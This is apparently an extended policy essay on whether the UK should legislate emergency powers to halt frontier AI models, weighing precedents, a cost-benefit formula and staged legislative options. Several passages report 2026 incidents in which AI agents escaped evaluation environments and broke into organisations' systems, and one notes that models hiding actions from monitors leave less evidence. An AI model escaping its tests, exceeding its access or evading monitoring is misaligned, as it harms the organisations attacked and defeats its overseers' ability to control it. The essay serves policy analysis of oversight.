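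OpenAI has stopped defending a purely voluntary system. In September it called for national rules that include independent assessments and criteria for when development should slow or stop, according to TechRadar's *Nowhere in the world, including the UK*. TechRadar also points out that a rich company can afford compulsory testing more easily than its smaller rivals. That commercial motive weakens OpenAI's endorsement of any particular rule, but it doesn't account for the company's own incidents.

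### The damage an early law can do

A law written early can fit later technology poorly. In 1865 Parliament limited steam-powered road vehicles to walking pace and required someone to walk ahead of them with a red flag. It did not exempt light motor vehicles from these rules until 1896. The EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident, which legislators never adapted to general-purpose models, may be a modern example.

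In December 2024, Jay Obernolte, the Republican co-chair of a US House task force on AI, said it would be "foolish" to think Congress knew enough to pass "one big bill next month" and be finished (Insurance Journal, *US House Task Force Releases ‘Blueprint’ for Federal AI Responsibility*, 2024). The task force instead favored what it called "incrementalism". Nineteen months later, Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, and his Democratic co-chair, Ted Lieu, introduced the Kill Switch Act. Both bills contain an emergency power over models, so wanting to legislate in small steps evidently doesn't rule out creating such a power early.

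Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute also objects to writing a law because of a single incident. His worry has good precedents. After several dog attacks in 1991, the UK Parliament rushed through the Dangerous Dogs Act, which required courts to order the destruction of banned dogs even when the dog had hurt nobody. Parliament gave the courts some discretion six years later.

By December 2026 the evidence came from more than one incident. Thierer's objection still applies in a narrower form, because most of the known cases involved evaluations of hacking ability in two companies' models. These cases are good evidence of how agents get out of tests, but they provide much less evidence about a model that sabotages a customer's systems after release or one that someone has stolen. A drafter who considered only these cases could write a trigger that missed both situations.

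To quantify the burden of regulation, Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the US, and 11% in the EU. She blames "regulatory friction". But the UK had no law on frontier models, so such a law can't explain its 7%. The four-point difference between the EU and the UK is a better indication of the effect of AI legislation, though it may have other causes too. A power that ministers use only after an incident wouldn't require companies to do anything before releasing a model, so it should cause less delay than the EU's rules, unless developers fear that ministers will misuse it.

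That fear is reasonable after the American export order of June 2026, but drafters can reduce it with written reasons, expiry dates and appeals.

David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people can easily change a technology while it is new, but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that change is slow and expensive. Supporters of early action and supporters of waiting both quote him. He himself advised favouring decisions that are easy to correct if they turn out to be wrong. A power of direction with a short expiry date does fairly well by that standard, because Parliament can let it lapse. A licensing system does worse, because companies and officials build their work around it.

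### Waiting for the evidence

The events of 2026 partly support the belief that warnings come before a disaster. AI agents broke into several organisations, nobody is known to have died, and legislators had months to consider what had happened. In most fields small accidents are far more common than large ones, so several small ones usually come before a disaster. Aviation regulators rely on this pattern when they collect reports of near misses.

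Waiting for small accidents to reveal gaps in the law works only if someone notices the accidents and tells the government, and Anthropic overlooked its own for about three months. In February 2026 a Conservative spokesman asked a Commons committee how big a problem AI incidents were and whether companies should have to report them, adding that "we do not know what we do not know" (TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15*). Under an amendment before the Commons in June, AISI would have received, within 72 hours, the technical details of any reported cyber incident that materially involved a machine-learning system.

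Written evidence on the Bill, published by the UK Parliament, objects that AISI had no right to such data. It also objects that ministers would have to report on how the law was working only every five years, while AISI's own research found that some relevant capabilities were doubling roughly every eight months. At that rate, they would double more than seven times between reports, an increase of about 180-fold. The projection is not reliable over five years, but it makes the reporting timetable look very slow.

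Evidence sometimes arrives quickly. Burnham told MPs that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. Those reports concern misuse rather than loss of control, and he gave no breakdown. AISI advised him that it was "highly uncertain" about the pace of progress, but that on the current path AI could advance beyond people's ability to oversee and control it. A government that accepts this advice has no good reason to assume that proof of serious gaps will come early enough for it to act.

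Casper and his colleagues add that the available evidence is a biased sample. Developers hold most of it and choose what to disclose, and researchers find it easier to study harms that have happened before than ones that haven't. Loss of control poses a further problem, because a model that gets better at hiding its actions from a monitor becomes more dangerous and leaves less evidence. A year without detected incidents could therefore mean either that the models are safe or that the monitoring has stopped working.

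### The Steel Act and the speed of Parliament

Parliament has passed a power of direction in a single day. It did so in spring 2025, when British Steel's Chinese owner, Jingye, was planning to close the two blast furnaces at Scunthorpe, the last in the country. The company began consulting on closure on 27 March. Talks about state support failed, and ministers concluded that Jingye was not buying the raw materials needed to keep the furnaces alight, and a furnace that cools down may never work again.

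Parliament returned from its Easter break on Saturday 12 April and passed the Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act, which became law that evening. The Act lets the Business Secretary direct a steel company to keep its plant running, and take control of the plant if the company doesn't comply. Disobeying a direction is a criminal offence. Some MPs asked for an expiry date, but the Act doesn't have one.

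This is a strong precedent for waiting to legislate, but the single day it took to pass the law is misleading. That day came 16 days after the company announced its plans, and after months of negotiation. Ministers knew which company and which furnaces were at issue, and had time to prepare a bill before the coke ran out. By contrast, OpenAI's agents went from one foothold at Hugging Face to control of several clusters in under 13 hours.

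A law passed as quickly as the Steel Act would have had mixed results in July 2026. OpenAI identified its agents as the probable attackers on Monday 20 July. If Parliament had passed a law the next day, ministers could have used it for eight days before the company shut down the last version of the model. They would have had only one more day if the power had already existed.

The best opportunity to intervene, however, was on 6 July, before OpenAI resumed testing. No prime minister would recall Parliament over a compromised server at one company in California. Emergency legislation requires an event alarming enough to persuade several hundred legislators within a day, and by then the easier early remedies may no longer be available.

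An emergency Act would also come too late for the government to train inspectors or rehearse a shutdown, because nobody can do either in a weekend. Parliament may be dissolved when ministers need it to pass the Act. Before the 2024 election, it was dissolved on 30 May, and the new Parliament did not meet until 9 July.

Laws passed quickly tend to be worse. In July 2014 Parliament took four days to pass the Data Retention and Investigatory Powers Act, which let ministers make phone and internet companies keep records of their customers' communications. A year later the High Court ruled that its main provisions were incompatible with EU law. People who fear a badly drafted AI law should therefore worry at least as much about one that MPs write in a panic after a disaster as about one they write too early.

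Ordinary legislation is far slower than the emergency procedure. The government introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in November 2025, and it was still not law a year later. The law firm Pinsent Masons describes an implementation period that runs into 2029. In a Lords debate on 4 June 2026, reported by Parallel Parliament (2026), one peer asked for a short AI law quickly, so that Parliament would not still be discussing it seven years later, as had happened with the Online Safety Act. Relying on Parliament to act quickly therefore means relying on the emergency procedure, because the normal one could easily take longer than several generations of models.

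### The price of an unused power

A simple comparison shows what the choice between holding a power now and passing one later depends on. Suppose that holding it costs H a year. In any year there is a chance q of an incident in which ministers would need it. If they had to pass a law first, they would lose D days, and on each of those days a direction would have prevented a loss of s. Holding the power is worthwhile when:

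H < q × s × D

The break-even chance of such an incident in any one year is therefore:

q = H / (s × D)

The figures here are invented. Suppose officials, inspections and exercises cost £10 million a year, and each year there is a 2% chance of a mistaken or abusive order that costs £500 million. Such orders then cost £10 million a year on average, so H is £20 million.

| Case | Yearly cost (H) | Days lost (D) | Loss per day (s) | Break-even chance per year |
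|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parliament acts in a day | £20 million | 1 | £100 million | 20% |
| Parliament takes 16 days, as with steel | £20 million | 16 | £100 million | 1.25% |
| 16 days, but a minor incident | £20 million | 16 | £1 million | Over 100% |
| One day, but a very large incident | £20 million | 1 | £2 billion | 1% |
| 16 days, with bad orders ten times as likely | £110 million | 16 | £100 million | About 7% |

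An MP in the Commons debate of 16 June quoted estimates that the 2025 cyberattack on Jaguar Land Rover cost between £1.6 billion and £2.1 billion. The company's factories were shut for about five weeks, which works out at roughly £50 million a day. The £100 million in the table is therefore about the daily cost of two such attacks.

The result depends most on the daily loss, because its plausible values are the furthest apart. In these examples, Parliament's speed changes the answer by a factor of 16, and a tenfold rise in bad orders changes it by a factor of less than six. Reducing the daily loss from £100 million to £1 million changes it by a factor of 100, and the power goes from well worth its cost to not worth it. People who are thinking of the theft of four code repositories will therefore want to wait, while those who imagine an agent inside the electricity grid will want the power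 now, even if the two groups agree about everything else.

The chance q is nearly as uncertain, and the incidents of 2026 don't measure it. An incident counts only if a direction would have added something to what the developer was already doing. D also has an upper limit, because the developer may end the incident before Parliament acts. OpenAI found the last version by itself nine days after identifying its agents, so a law that took 16 days would have come a week too late.

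The formula also assumes that losses build up evenly. If an attack does nearly all its damage in the first hour, a standing power won't prevent much more than an emergency law would, and the money would be better spent on prevention. A standing power is most valuable in an incident that lasts days or weeks and keeps getting worse.

### Ways to legislate in part

Parliament has options between creating a full power now and doing nothing until a disaster. Each option in the table changes either the drawbacks of holding the power or the delay before ministers can use it. The delays are estimates.

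| Option | What companies must do beforehand | Delay before a first direction | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powers to gather evidence | Report incidents and admit inspectors | As long as a new Act takes | Officials may see a danger and be unable to stop it |
| A draft bill kept ready | Nothing | A day or more, if Parliament can meet | Nobody has prepared |
| A dormant power | Nothing, unless duties to prepare start at once | Hours to months, depending on the remaining step | Ministers may never take that step |
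| A standing power that expires | Prepare fully | Hours | Parliament may renew it out of habit |
| Thresholds agreed in advance | Test models against the thresholds | Hours, if crossing one activates the power | The danger may not cross any of them |

Powers to gather evidence have the widest support. Dario Amodei's November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes legislation that would include risk assessments, testing and auditing, independent evaluators and measures to manage the pace of frontier development, according to IBTimes UK. Most of these measures would produce information. Managing the pace goes further than evidence-first lawmaking because it would restrict development before anyone had demonstrated a disaster. Slowing a whole industry is also a different task from stopping one model after an incident. Amodei runs Anthropic, which would have to follow these rules.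 Anthropic's own draft bill set a very high bar for using the emergency power it proposed.

On a day like 6 July, an official with only evidence powers would have the report about the server and could send inspectors, but if the company wanted to resume testing, she could only try to persuade it not to.

Britain has drafted emergency legislation in advance, to be introduced only if needed. In 2011 the government cut the maximum time that police could hold a terrorism suspect without charge from 28 days to 14, and published draft bills that would restore the longer limit in an emergency. A parliamentary committee doubted that this would work, because MPs could hardly debate the need for extra time without prejudicing the suspects' trials, and Parliament might not be sitting. MPs would have similar difficulty debating an AI bill if the reasons for it included an unfixed software flaw. But a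 published draft would at least have had some scrutiny before the emergency, which the Act of 2014 did not.

A dormant power is on the statute book but takes effect only after a further step. Sobel's amendment would have created one, since it said that regulations "may" give ministers the last-resort powers. The duties on data centres to install equipment and hold exercises would also have waited for those regulations. The government, which opposed the amendment, would have had to write the regulations, so it could have kept the whole scheme from taking effect by not writing them. In 2017 Parliament passed a law requiring pornography sites to check their users' ages, and ministers abandoned it two years later without bringing it into force.

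Peers argued about this kind of power in March 2026, when the government asked for authority to amend the Online Safety Act by regulations to deal with illegal AI-generated content. Lord Hanson, the minister, defended the broad wording by arguing that AI was changing too fast for fixed categories. Baroness Kidron replied that the amendment "creates powers, but offers no promise of protection" (de Wolfe, *Lords vote will make it illegal to supply AI chatbots*). She also objected to letting one minister rewrite what Parliament had spent eight years debating. Lord Clement-Jones made a similar point about the cyber Bill. He proposed removing a power that would let ministers amend the Act itself, following a recommendation from the Lords committee that scrutinises such powers (UK Parliament, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, list of amendments).

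A drafter can meet most of these objections by writing the trigger, the measures and the safeguards into the Act and leaving only the start date to ministers. Companies' duties to report incidents and list their running models could begin immediately. Bringing the other powers into force should also be quick. Both Houses normally approve important regulations before they take effect, which can take weeks, but an urgent procedure lets ministers bring regulations into force at once. These regulations lapse unless Parliament approves them within a set time, often 28 or 40 days.

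An expiry date means ministers have to persuade Parliament to keep the power. The 2014 data law was due to expire at the end of 2016, and Parliament replaced it in time with a much longer Act that several committees had examined. This safeguard can fail, as it did with the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act, which Parliament passed in November 1974, eight days after bombs killed 21 people in Birmingham, and kept renewing or re-enacting for a quarter of a century. An AI statute could make renewal depend on an independent report on how often ministers had used or threatened to use the power, and whether developers had cooperated without it.

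Agreeing on thresholds for intervention now would settle part of the argument before an incident. In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), Holden Karnofsky describes promises of the form "if a model can do X, its developer must have protection Y in place", with a pause in development if it doesn't. Parliament could set conditions on government powers in the same way. For example, the power to halt a model might take effect when a model had escaped from a test environment at two different companies, or when a developer had failed to stop an escaped model within 48 hours. Sceptics and supporters would have to say what would change their minds before either side knows which company the next incident will involve.

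Thresholds set in advance may not cover what a dangerous model does, so ministers would need some way to act below them, perhaps with Parliament's approval within a few days. Someone also has to decide when a model or an incident has crossed a threshold. A developer would have a conflict of interest, and AISI can't judge reliably while companies can choose what to show it, so thresholds would work only alongside a legal right to the evidence.
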